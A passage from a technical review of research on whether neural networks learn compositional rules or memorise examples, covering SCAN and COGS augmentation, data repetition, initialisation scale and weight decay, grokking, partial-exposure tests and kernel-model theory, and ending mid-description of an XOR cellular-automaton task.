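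The frozen weights must already have contained rules that would work for a new verb, so the second stage only had to connect "jump" to them. The unfrozen network also began the second stage with general rules available, but training on less varied data still led it to a solution that failed on "jump". This is a problem for the argument that networks learn rules when rules are the more economical solution, because it shows that gradient descent doesn't automatically keep that solution.

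Patel and colleagues increased the size of the transformer's embeddings and internal representations, and retuned the other settings for each size. All the sizes scored almost perfectly on the random split, but accuracy on jump generally fell as the network grew. Training on more verbs reduced this drop. Patel and colleagues suggest that larger networks may memorise such small datasets.

Zhou and colleagues' results with deeper networks fit this pattern. With two invented versions of each word, a six-layer transformer scored 32% on the jump test and a three-layer one scored 77%, but with 200 versions both scored above 99%.

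### Even and uneven variety

Adding verbs helps much less if most of them are rare. Patel and colleagues tried training sets in which the number of commands per verb increased linearly, quadratically or much more steeply. The transformer generalised well in the linear and quadratic cases, even with fewer verbs. It struggled in the steepest case, where a tenth of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, three tenths had 10, and the rest had only one.

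Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, measure this kind of variety with entropy. If verb v makes up a share p(v) of the verbs in a given position, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

The entropy H is zero if the same verb always occurs. It is highest if all the verbs are equally common, when it equals log₂ of the number of verbs. In Patel and colleagues' steepest case, 100 verbs would have an entropy of about 3.8 bits, the same as 14 equally common verbs.

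Wold and colleagues used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joined two clauses. One verb never occurred in a particular clause during training but always occurred there in the test. The researchers varied the entropy of the verb distribution in the other clause from 0 bits to the maximum of 3. Test accuracy rose with this entropy for a transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. The transformer's accuracy differed little between training on 3,000 and 6,000 distinct commands.

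Entropy doesn't fully predict accuracy, however. At 2 bits, the transformer scored close to 100% when all eight verbs occurred unevenly, but only about 80% when four verbs occurred equally often. All three standard networks did poorly at 1 bit, but a specialised network built to treat all verbs alike solved the task at every level, including 0 bits. The task was therefore solvable from the data, but the standard networks needed much more variety to find a general solution.

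### Varied structures and larger datasets

Moisio and colleagues tested whether variety helps with new structures as much as with new words. They made 120 SCAN training sets of nearly equal size, with different numbers of invented verbs, phrase structures such as "opposite", and larger structures that rearrange three phrases. They held back most uses of one item of each kind. Accuracy on the held-back uses was about 0–3% when the training set had few other items of the same kind, and 60–90% when it had many.

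Adding phrase structures had mixed effects. With ten extra verbs, adding 90 structures raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%, but with 90 extra verbs, it lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%. Moisio and colleagues attribute the decrease to the fixed size of the training set, since more structures meant fewer examples of each.

They also returned to the COGS test in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" become subjects. Adding 60% more sentences with the original structures left accuracy at about 2%. Adding noun phrases with adjectives, relative clauses, plurals and phrases such as "eating a bone" raised accuracy to 69%. Also adding verb tenses and two artificial kinds of noun phrase raised it to 92%.

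Adding variety to the training set also increased its compound divergence from the test set. Keysers and colleagues had found lower accuracy at higher divergence, but here accuracy and divergence rose together. The measure doesn't distinguish between a test set with more unfamiliar combinations and a training set with more varied examples.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a similar result for images. More varied concepts and combinations improved generalisation, but up to four times as much data of the same kind gave only limited improvement.

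### Smaller gains on natural language

Zhou and colleagues tried augmentation on GeoQuery, a set of 880 human-written questions about US geography, each paired with a formal query. They invented extra versions of place names instead of verbs. They used both the question split, which tests new questions, and the harder query split, which tests questions whose formal queries don't occur in training.

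| Versions added | SCAN jump | GeoQuery, query split | GeoQuery, question split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 45.9% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 45.7% | 65.5% |

The largest improvement on GeoQuery was about five percentage points. Zhou and colleagues note that unfamiliar words are only one of GeoQuery's difficulties, so extra place names can't solve the rest. Scores on the query split also vary by three or four points between runs, so the differences between its augmented versions are uncertain.

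To separate the effect of the number of words from that of dataset size, one comparison used 20 versions of each word but cut the dataset to the size of the one with two versions. On around-right, this raised accuracy from 73% to 96%. On the GeoQuery query split, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.9% to 43.6%, perhaps because each place name then had too few examples.

In another experiment, they copied the entire vocabulary, including words like "and" and "twice", and rewrote the training set with each copy. For example, "walk left and jump" became "walk2 left2 and2 jump2". With a vocabulary 200 times the original size, the transformer scored 95.5% on around-right, up from 19.9%. The copied words never occur alongside the original ones, so they provide no direct evidence that "left" and "right" are interchangeable. But they multiply the number of examples that a table would have to store,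 so this is some of the best evidence for the argument that models learn rules when memorising would take too much storage. The gain on GeoQuery was only about one point.

The difficulty of the examples also matters. When Zhou and colleagues cut the maximum length of training commands in an extended version of SCAN from 500 words to 62, accuracy on a jump test rose from 17% to 47%. Models trained only on simple examples did badly on three natural-language datasets, probably because those examples covered too few ways of phrasing things. On the one dataset that specifically tested new combinations, models trained on an equal mix of the easiest and hardest examples did slightly better than those trained on the hardest alone (39.4% against 38.4%).

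### When repetition hurts and when it helps

Zhou and colleagues also expected frequent repetition to encourage memorising. They tested this on GeoQuery by changing the order of the examples but not the number of training steps. In "example repetition", the network trained on only a random fifth of the examples for the first fifth of training. They then added the rest gradually, so that the network trained on the full set for the last fifth. "Primitive repetition" followed the same schedule, but the initial examples contained only a fifth of the place names.

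| Training set and schedule | Query split | Question split |
|---|---|---|
| Original, normal order | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Original, example repetition | 24.8% | 55.5% |
| Original, primitive repetition | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| Twentyfold, normal order | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Twentyfold, example repetition | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Twentyfold, primitive repetition | 31.4% | 49.1% |

In the original data, a fifth of the examples is fewer than 200 questions, and the network saw each of them thousands of times before it saw any others. With the larger dataset, repeating random examples did little harm, but repeating a few place names was still harmful. Variety early in training therefore seems to matter more than avoiding repeats. The schedules also gave the network less time with examples introduced later, so repetition may not explain all of the harm.

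*FictionalQA* (2025) summarises consistent evidence that passages repeated in a large language model's training data become easier to extract word for word, and that removing duplicates often improves overall performance.

Repetition can also help. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two whole numbers up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. They trained every network on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but varied the number of distinct examples.

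| Distinct examples | Average repeats | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 3.0% |

Networks that were shown almost every example only once never learned the task, and those with training sets of 10 million or fewer examples overfitted. Repetition also helped in two other mathematical tasks. In some of these experiments, repeating a small random subset often and mixing it with examples shown only once was enough.

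These results don't contradict those on GeoQuery. The best training sets for multiplication still contained tens of millions of distinct examples, which are much harder to memorise than 200 questions. Charton and Kempe also drew their training and test examples from the same distribution, so they didn't test held-out combinations. Their experiments show that repetition can help a network learn a task at all, but not whether the network would apply what it learned to a new kind of input.

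*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar finding for a pretrained language model with seven billion weights. It compared repeated training on 200 long worked solutions with a single pass over a larger set, using the same number of weight updates. Repetition gave better results and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. But the model had already trained on a huge variety of text, so this is weak evidence about how a network starting from random weights would learn from 200 examples.

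## How starting weights and training time affect the choice between memory and rules

Many different sets of weights fit the same training examples, so what a network learns depends partly on where gradient descent starts and when it stops. Csordás and colleagues' COGS scores, for example, depended heavily on the random seed.

### Four operations applied in pairs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the starting point in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. In their task, a transformer's answer to one held-out combination indicates which solution it has learned. Each input is a row of symbols, most of them numbers from 20 to 99, with two operation symbols side by side somewhere among them. There are four operations:

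| Symbol | Operation |
|---|---|
| a | x + 5 |
| b | x + 1 |
| c | x − 2 |
| d | x − 8 |

The model has to apply both operations to the number just before them and ignore the other numbers. For "23 a b 43 46 74 54 44 72", the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

1. The four operations form 16 ordered pairs. For 14 of these, the training set gives the correct answers.
2. For "c d", the correct answer would be x − 10, but the training set always gives x − 6.
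3. The training set leaves out "d c" altogether.
4. After training, the researchers test the model on "d c".

A model that has learned the four operations separately should answer x − 10. A model that ignores the order of the symbols should treat "d c" like "c d" and answer x − 6.

Zhang and colleagues classify x − 6 as the memory-based answer, but it also follows from a real regularity. The other five mixed pairs give the same result in either order, so "a b" gives the same result as "b a". A model that answers x − 6 has therefore learned something general about pairs, although it hasn't separated the operations within them.

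The researchers drew each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ gives smaller starting weights. In a layer with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 for γ = 0.5, a common default, and about 0.008 for γ = 0.8.

The models gave x − 6 for "d c" with nearly 100% accuracy when their starting weights were large, but favoured x − 10 when the weights were small. In deep models with the largest starting weights, accuracy fell below 90% even on new sequences containing familiar pairs. A transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, showed a similar shift from x − 6 to x − 10.

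These accuracies are somewhat inflated. For each of three seeds, the researchers tried nine learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and kept the highest score for each of the two answers, then averaged across the seeds. The results therefore show which solution a starting scale can lead to, but not how reliably it does so.

### Why small weights might favour rules

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by complexity. A network that starts with tiny weights can compute very little at first and must enlarge them to fit the data. They argue that it therefore learns four operations, the solution that needs the least growth. A network with larger starting weights can already produce complicated outputs, so small adjustments are enough to fit ten unordered pairs, with a separate answer for each number. With the largest weights, it can fit every training sequence individually.

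The networks' internal workings fit this description. In two-layer models that answered x − 10, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second layer combined the results. In those that answered x − 6, the first layer merged the two operation symbols, and the model combined them with the number only afterwards. The models with small starting weights also had nearly the same representation for different inputs with the same answer, such as "36 c c" and "30 b b", which both give 32.

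The weights also showed signs of lower complexity. With small starting weights, many neurons in the first attention layer ended up with input weights pointing in the same few directions, so the layer behaved like a smaller one. These measurements alone don't show that low complexity causes rule learning, since learning four simple operations might itself lead to simple weights.

A follow-up by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, provides a stronger test. If small starting weights favour a few shared operations, each exception to those operations should slow training. If large starting weights favour separate entries, exceptions should make little difference. The researchers gave a growing number of pairs rule-breaking answers and measured training time, averaged over nine runs per setting. The results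 matched both predictions.

### Weight decay and four kinds of solution

The follow-up also varied weight decay, the penalty on large weights. This time the researchers held out both "c d" and "d c", so the training set contained no exceptions. With weight decay fixed at a low value, reducing the starting weights of a ten-layer GPT-2 model took it through four kinds of solution:

| Starting weights | What the model learns | Familiar pairs in new sequences | Held-out pairs |
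|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Individual sequences | Poor | Poor |
| Large | Each ordered pair | Good | Poor, with different answers for "c d" and "d c" |
| Smaller | Each unordered pair | Good | Poor, but usually the same answer for both |
| Smallest | Each operation | Good | Good |

The two middle rows resemble the learner described earlier that stores a table of clauses. An ordinary test set can't distinguish them from the last row.

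Stronger weight decay moved the models in the same direction as smaller starting weights. In the 2024 experiments, a higher learning rate did too, within limits. Zhang and colleagues treat smaller starting weights and stronger weight decay as one strategy, which they call complexity control.

On more familiar tasks, including SCAN's "turn left" split and COGS, models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large starting weights and weak weight decay at every training set size tested. With 20,000 COGS training examples, both kinds of model scored over 99% on the ordinary test but differed substantially on the generalisation set. In another task, models learned to add numbers up to 999 without seeing sums in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. Models with small starting weights or strong weight decay were generally accurate on the missing sums,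 while models with neither made errors.

The SCAN and COGS comparisons changed the starting weights and weight decay together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The "turn left" split is also much easier than the jump split. The transformer in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* failed the jump split under every weight decay schedule, so weight decay alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a network treat "jump" as a verb.

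Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the internal mechanism only in small models trained on artificial data. They also warn that favouring rules may make a model worse at remembering facts.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on larger language models in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*. They trained pairs of models that differed only in starting scale and weight decay, and compared them on 15 benchmarks.

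| Model | Training text | Average gain | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 600 billion tokens | 4.6 points | 21.8 → 40.2 | 49.9 → 52.5 |
| 2.4 billion weights | 1 trillion tokens | 3.4 points | 52.8 → 63.8 | 60.4 → 64.4 |

The gains on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, suggest that complexity control need not damage a model's memory for facts. The larger model lost half a point on a harder version of MMLU, which was the only loss. But these benchmarks don't hold out particular combinations from training, so better scores on them are not direct evidence that the models learned compositional rules.

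Small starting weights can also slow training and, in larger models, cause sudden jumps in the loss. Hang and colleagues used γ = 1 for the smaller model and 0.58 for the larger one, and added normalisation steps to keep training stable.

### Learning the rule long after fitting the examples

A network can also move from one solution to another during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described a dramatic case in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic with a fixed set of numbers, such as division modulo 97. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size.

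A network trained on a random half of the division table answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement on unseen examples grokking.

A random test set is harder here than in SCAN, because a SCAN command contains whole clauses that a network can store and reuse, while an equation such as "5 divided by 12" has no smaller part with an answer of its own. A table of the training equations would therefore fail on the half left out of training.

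The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, the network had to train on roughly 25–30% of the table to generalise in a reasonable time. In that range, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods tried.

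Some networks never generalised in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even networks trained on 95% of the table only memorised their training examples within 100,000 steps. This doesn't show whether they would have learned the rule with more training.

### How a cheaper solution can take over

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network develops two kinds of circuit, or mechanisms that compute an answer. One kind memorises the training examples, and the other is general and also works on new examples. The network's output is a mixture of the two.

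With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is correct, a network can reduce the prediction loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which increase the penalty. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces high scores with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

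Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. The memorising circuit fits the training data first. As the general circuit develops, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit, which raises test accuracy. Varma and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time in a small simulation. Test performance stayed poor when the general circuit was less efficient, and improved without a delay when both circuits were learned equally fast.

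The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store almost every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A general circuit doesn't have to change. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, which led Varma and colleagues to two predictions that their experiments confirmed:

- If a network that has already learned the rule continues training on a dataset well below the critical size, it returns to memorising and its test accuracy falls. They call this ungrokking.
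- Near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of the two circuits. In one example, test accuracy rose late in training but stopped at 83%.

Ungrokking resembles the two-stage experiment by Patel and colleagues, where a transformer lost its general solution during further training on less varied data.

Power and colleagues produced their million-step delay without weight decay, so efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offer a related explanation based more directly on the size of the weights. They found that training loss is typically low for any sufficiently large weights, while test loss is low only within a middle range of weight sizes. A network whose weights are above that range can fit the training examples immediately but can't generalise until its weights shrink. Liu and colleagues used this mismatch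 to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. In both grokking and Zhang and colleagues' experiments, large starting weights favour memorising.

A solution that appears late in training can use the same reasoning as one that appears sooner. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared transformers that had to chain two facts together. One model trained for a long time with few examples of such chains, and another trained more briefly with chains covering all the facts. Internally, both learned to find the item linking the two facts and then use it to reach the answer.

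### Timing memorisation and rule learning

If grokking depends on whether memorisation or generalisation develops first, it should be possible to measure the speed of each separately. Song and Ye (2026) did this for modular division in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They timed memorisation by training transformers on the same amount of data with random answers, so there was no rule to learn. They timed generalisation by training on the real task and recording when accuracy on unseen equations reached 99%.

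Small models learned the rule with no delay, even some that had enough capacity to store the whole training set. A network that can memorise therefore won't necessarily do so first. Larger models learned both tasks faster, but their memorisation sped up more. Grokking began consistently, in all ten seeds, near the model size at which memorisation became as fast as generalisation.

Across ten versions of the task with different moduli, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size 32% below the prediction. Song and Ye also varied the starting weights, but too few of those runs gave a clear result to support a conclusion.

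Detkov and Thomson (2026) found a delay in a different kind of task in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* They created artificial worlds with 1,024 states and actions that move between them. In one world, "left" and "right" are opposites, so learning that "left" leads from state 2 to state 1 is enough to infer that "right" leads from state 1 to state 2. They trained transformers on 95% of the individual moves and held out moves that the training moves implied.

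When the transformers had to predict the result of two actions without seeing the state in between, they learned all the training moves by step 1,200. They took 16,000 steps, about 13 times as long, to get half of the held-out moves right, and eventually reached at least 93%. These figures are averages over five seeds.

When the transformers were given the intermediate state, they stayed at chance on the held-out moves, even with larger models and more computation. This is probably because a table of single moves is enough to make every prediction in that version, whereas the two-action version also requires the model to learn that "left" followed by "right" returns to the starting state. More training time therefore helps only if using the rule improves the network's predictions on the training task.

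Memorisation can also come second. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) studied networks that generate new patterns in *The two clocks and the innovation window*. Each pattern had 36 black or white squares, divided into groups that had to satisfy an even-number rule. The researchers mainly used diffusion models, which turn random noise into patterns, but found similar behaviour in GPT-style sequence models. They recorded two times:

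- the rule-learning time, when more than 90% of the generated patterns obeyed the rule
- the memorisation time, when more than 10% of them were exact copies of training examples

The rule-learning time rose about tenfold with each extra square per group, from roughly 1,000 steps for groups of two to 10,000 for three and 100,000 for four. The number of training examples had little effect on it. The memorisation time barely changed with the rule but grew with the number of training examples N, taking about 35 × N^1.14 steps, or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 examples.

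Wang and colleagues call the period between these times the innovation window, when the model generates valid patterns that aren't copies. The window is narrower for harder rules and wider with more data. With groups of six, models didn't learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 examples, because they began copying first, but they did learn it from 4,096 or more.

| Task | When the network fits or copies training examples | When it learns the rule |
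|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | Under 1,000 steps | About 1,000,000 steps |
| Worlds with opposite actions | 1,200 steps | 16,000 steps, for half of the held-out moves |
| Patterns with groups of three, 4,096 examples | About 460,000 steps | About 10,000 steps |

The order probably differs partly because "memorisation" means different things in these tasks. The first two only require the network to give the right answer to a training question, while the third requires it to reproduce a complete training pattern without a prompt.

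"Learning the rule" in the third task also demands less than the phrase suggests, because a model can obey the rule by storing valid groups and recombining them. There are only four valid groups of three squares and 32 of six. Wang and colleagues found that even with larger groups, of up to 12 squares, most of the valid groups the models generated had occurred in training. The new patterns were mainly new combinations of memorised parts.

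### What one training run can establish

If a researcher had stopped the division experiment after 10,000 steps, training accuracy would have been nearly perfect and test accuracy close to chance. The researcher could have correctly said that the network hadn't yet generalised, but not that this kind of network can only memorise division tables. Looking only at the end of training can also mislead, because a researcher studying the pattern generators might see many copies and miss the earlier period when the models produced new valid patterns.

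Results from a single seed can also mislead. Varma and colleagues point out that near the critical dataset size, the random starting weights may determine whether a network ends up using the memorising or the generalising circuit. Error rates in Jiang and colleagues' jump experiments also varied widely between runs.

To show that a model memorises, researchers therefore need to test several seeds and more than one starting scale and weight decay setting. They also need test scores from many points in training, including well after training accuracy becomes perfect. No fixed amount of extra training is enough, since the delay was about thirteenfold in one of these tasks and a thousandfold in another. A failure shows only that the network did not learn the rule under those settings in that time.

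Lake and Baroni's original jump experiment used a large training set, but each run made only about seven passes through it. The million-step division run made roughly 100,000 passes through a much smaller set. Longer training alone still seems unlikely to solve the jump problem, because it also strengthens the false rule that only the one-word command produces JUMP.

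## Experiments that separate rule-following from similarity to stored examples

A correct answer to a held-out combination can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one, because different strategies can produce it. In Zhang and colleagues' number task, for example, a model that had learned each operation separately and a model that ignored their order would both answer "b a" correctly after training on "a b". The two strategies gave different answers for "d c" only because the training set gave a false answer for "c d".

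In psychology, exemplar-based generalisation means responding to a new case according to its overall similarity to stored examples. For a network, the term describes how it behaves, whether or not it keeps a list of examples and searches it.

One way to test whether a model follows rules or relies on similar stored examples is to remove the training examples closest to the test cases. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested GPT-2 this way on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test sums at random, the model answered all of them correctly. They then held out a block of 441 sums in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60, about 4% of the total. Accuracy fell sharply inside the block, although every number in it still occurred in training sums. Holding out blocks elsewhere produced similar drops in accuracy.

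Such a hole shows that the model relied on nearby sums, but not every model leaves one. Zhang and colleagues' models generally filled a similar gap when they had small starting weights or strong weight decay. The test also predicts only that an exemplar learner will do badly, not which answers it will give.

### The partial exposure test

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a sharper test. The learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names and has to work out that colour alone determines the name. After training, it has to name a green circle.

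| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | Dax | Dax |
| Cue conflict | Green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | Either | Either |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep, purple circle = fep | Dax | Either |

The zero-shot condition can't distinguish a learner that follows rules from one that relies on similarity to stored examples, because neither has seen a circle and the green diamond is both the example that fits the colour rule and the most similar stored example.

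In the partial exposure condition, diamonds have both names, so shape can't determine the name and a rule learner relies on colour. An exemplar learner compares the green circle with each stored example. The green circle shares its colour with the green diamond (dax) and its shape with the purple circle (fep), so the two names tie. The purple diamond shares neither feature with it, so it doesn't break the tie.

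The cue conflict condition is a control that measures whether a network finds colour easier to learn than shape, or the reverse. Dasgupta and colleagues then measure exemplar-based behaviour as the zero-shot accuracy minus the partial exposure accuracy. A pure rule learner scores zero, because the extra purple circle does not change its answer.

One experiment tested an LSTM that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". In the partial exposure condition, "film" appeared in some training reviews of one sentiment and in none of the other, and the test used reviews of the second sentiment that contained it. The LSTM scored 84% in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% after partial exposure. The second score is below 50% because "film" was easier for the network to learn than sentiment. It scored lower still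 in the cue conflict condition, at 19.7%, so partial exposure had taught it something about sentiment, but not enough to ignore the word.

Image classifiers showed the same pattern. One network correctly classified blond men as male about 75% of the time when its training set contained no blond people. Adding photographs of blond women to the set lowered this to about 60%, although a network that had learned a rule could have ignored them.

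A network could also score low after partial exposure because it relies on the correlation between shape and label, without comparing whole examples. Every circle in the training set is a fep, so shape is a partly reliable clue. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that other training sets with the same correlation gave much better results. But any such set has to include some examples of the tested combination, which would make the test easier anyway, so their control doesn't rule out the correlation as the cause.

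### Rules from the weights, exemplars from the prompt

A transformer can draw on information stored in its weights during training and on examples in its current input, often called the context or prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial exposure test on both in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Each input was a sequence of twelve labelled items, followed by one item for the model to label. Each item had two features, each a cluster of random numbers, so neither was easier to learn.

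To test what the transformers had learned in their weights, the researchers kept the labels fixed throughout training and made the twelve examples irrelevant to the final item. The transformers labelled the held-out combination by the rule, and the result did not vary across ten runs.

For the test of information given in context, transformers were first trained on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so the model had to read them from the examples. The final item always belonged to one of the classes shown, so a rule and a comparison with examples worked equally well. When these transformers received a partial exposure sequence, they chose the two competing labels about equally often. The sequence also contained an unrelated third label, which helped show that the models were not just guessing.

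Chan and colleagues changed this tendency by training a transformer on partial exposure sequences that required the rule. The transformer then applied the rule to new sequences too.

Chan and colleagues also tested language models pretrained on ordinary text. For example, a model might be told that red triangles and red squares are "hib" and blue squares are "fep", then asked about a blue triangle. A model with 70 billion weights chose the answer that follows the colour rule, "fep", more often than in the cue conflict control, though not always. The effect was weaker with 7 billion weights and almost absent with one billion. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only larger models learn to use them in context. They couldn't test what the language models had stored in their weights, because they would have needed to control the training data.

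The result for weights seems to conflict with Dasgupta and colleagues' findings, since their LSTM and image classifiers had also stored their examples in weights. Unequal features explain only part of the difference. "Film" was easier to learn than sentiment, but Dasgupta and colleagues still found some exemplar-based behaviour when they tested small networks on points in a plane, where the two features were equivalent. The networks, data and training differed between the papers, so the cause remains unclear.

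Transformers can be fully rule-based in this test and still fail on SCAN's "jump" commands, because a "rule" here means using one feature and ignoring the other. A network can label the green circle by colour alone, but to answer "jump twice" it has to combine the word for the action with the word for the number of repetitions. A one-feature rule is probably the simplest way to fit the coloured shapes. In SCAN, the false rule that "jump" produces JUMP only when it appears alone may be simpler than the right one. Chan and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that transformers store compositional rules in their weights.

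Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with those of each strategy across many inputs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for sequences in which a set of probabilities governs the step from one state to the next. One type of reference predictor memorises the sets of probabilities used in training and infers which of them produced the current sequence. Another type generalises by estimating the probabilities from the current sequence alone. Whichever type better matches the transformer's predictions indicates which strategy the transformer is using. During training, the transformer's loss levelled off at values close to those of the reference predictors.

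### How similarity can produce part of a rule

So far the two strategies have appeared as alternatives, but one mathematical model combines them. A kernel model predicts the output for a new input x from its similarity to every training input xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Here K measures similarity and training sets the numbers aᵢ. Very wide networks, and networks with large starting weights, behave approximately like this.

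Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied the case in which similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then equally similar to a red square and a blue circle, and less similar to a blue square. For inputs with two components, they proved that the model's answer to a training example has three parts:

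f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The first two terms belong to the separate components, and the third to the whole pair. A pair that never occurred in training has no pair term, so the model's answer for it is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). With more than two components, the model can also use terms for any smaller groups that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "conjunction-wise additivity".

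A method based entirely on similarity can follow a rule if the rule is a sum of separate values for each item. For example, it can learn an ordering by giving each item a rank and comparing the ranks. But it can't learn to infer that A and C belong to the same group from the facts that A goes with B and B goes with C, because the effect of one item depends on the other.

Pair terms distort the rule even when it is a sum. Suppose a model learns to add numbers from −4 to 4, presented as arbitrary symbols, and its training set contains every sum in which at least one number is 0. Its internal representation gives a share of 0.4 to each separate number and 0.2 to the pair. The model learns 3 + 0 = 3 perfectly, but it splits the answer between the symbol "3" and the pair "3 and 0" in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the symbol contributes 2 and the pair contributes 1. The symbol "0" contributes nothing,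 because the positive and negative sums it appears in cancel out.

| Sum | First number | Second number | Pair | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 0 (training) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 + 1 (training) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 1 (new) | 2 | 0.67 | None | 2.67 | 4 |

The missing 1.33 is the part of the two training answers that the model stored with whole examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak". In general, the model multiplies the correct answer by

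m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share given to each separate number and p is how many numbers appear with every possible partner in training. (The formula assumes that these numbers average zero, as does the full range.) In the example, S = 0.4 and p = 1, so m is two thirds. If the training set instead contained every sum with a 4 or a −4, p would be 2 and the answer to 3 + 1 would improve to 3.2. Only a representation with no share for the pair, where S = 0.5, removes the error completely.

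A share of 0.2 for the pair is realistic. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) puts the share at about 0.15 for a common type of network with one hidden layer. According to the paper, a model with no share for the pair can only follow a general rule, while a model with nothing but the pair is a lookup table that can't generalise at all.

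The same theory covers partial exposure. An answer's margin is 1 for a training example, 0 when the model favours neither answer and negative when the answer is wrong. If both features have equal shares, the margin for the green circle is S / (1 − S) in the zero-shot condition and 2S² / (1 − 2S²) after partial exposure. With S = 0.4, these are 0.67 and 0.47. The model still favours the rule's answer after partial exposure, but the smaller margin means that noise in the inputs would cause errors more often. Accuracy can therefore drop after partial exposure even if the model has partly learned the rule.

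The other problem that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe, "shortcut bias", can make every held-out answer wrong. In their task, a context signal determines which of two features sets the category. The hardest version leaves out of training every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. When the first feature matters, two thirds of the remaining inputs belong to category 1. When the second matters, two thirds belong to category 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training set right from the context signal alone and memorise the rest as whole examples. This shortcut gives the wrong category for every held-out input. The kernel models scored either 0% or 100% on these inputs, depending on their representation.

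Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions in three kinds of image network, using pictures of digits or objects as the components. The networks underestimated new sums roughly in proportion to their size, and more varied training sets generally reduced the error. In the convolutional network, moving the two digits closer together increased both the pair's share and the underestimate. All three kinds of network scored below chance on the hardest context task. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their exact size. The experiments did not include language models or sequences of varying length.

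The theory also assumes that the representation stays fixed during training. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained simple networks from very small starting weights, the representation changed and the networks solved the grouping task that kernel models can't. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that small starting weights favour learning rules.

### A rule that makes every nearest example misleading

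*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses a task in which predicting from similar examples gives the wrong answer. A row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A table of eight entries fully describes this rule, known as XOR.

Gray hid one entry by leaving out the training loss wherever that pattern occurred. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, for which the correct next value is 1. The other seven entries are:

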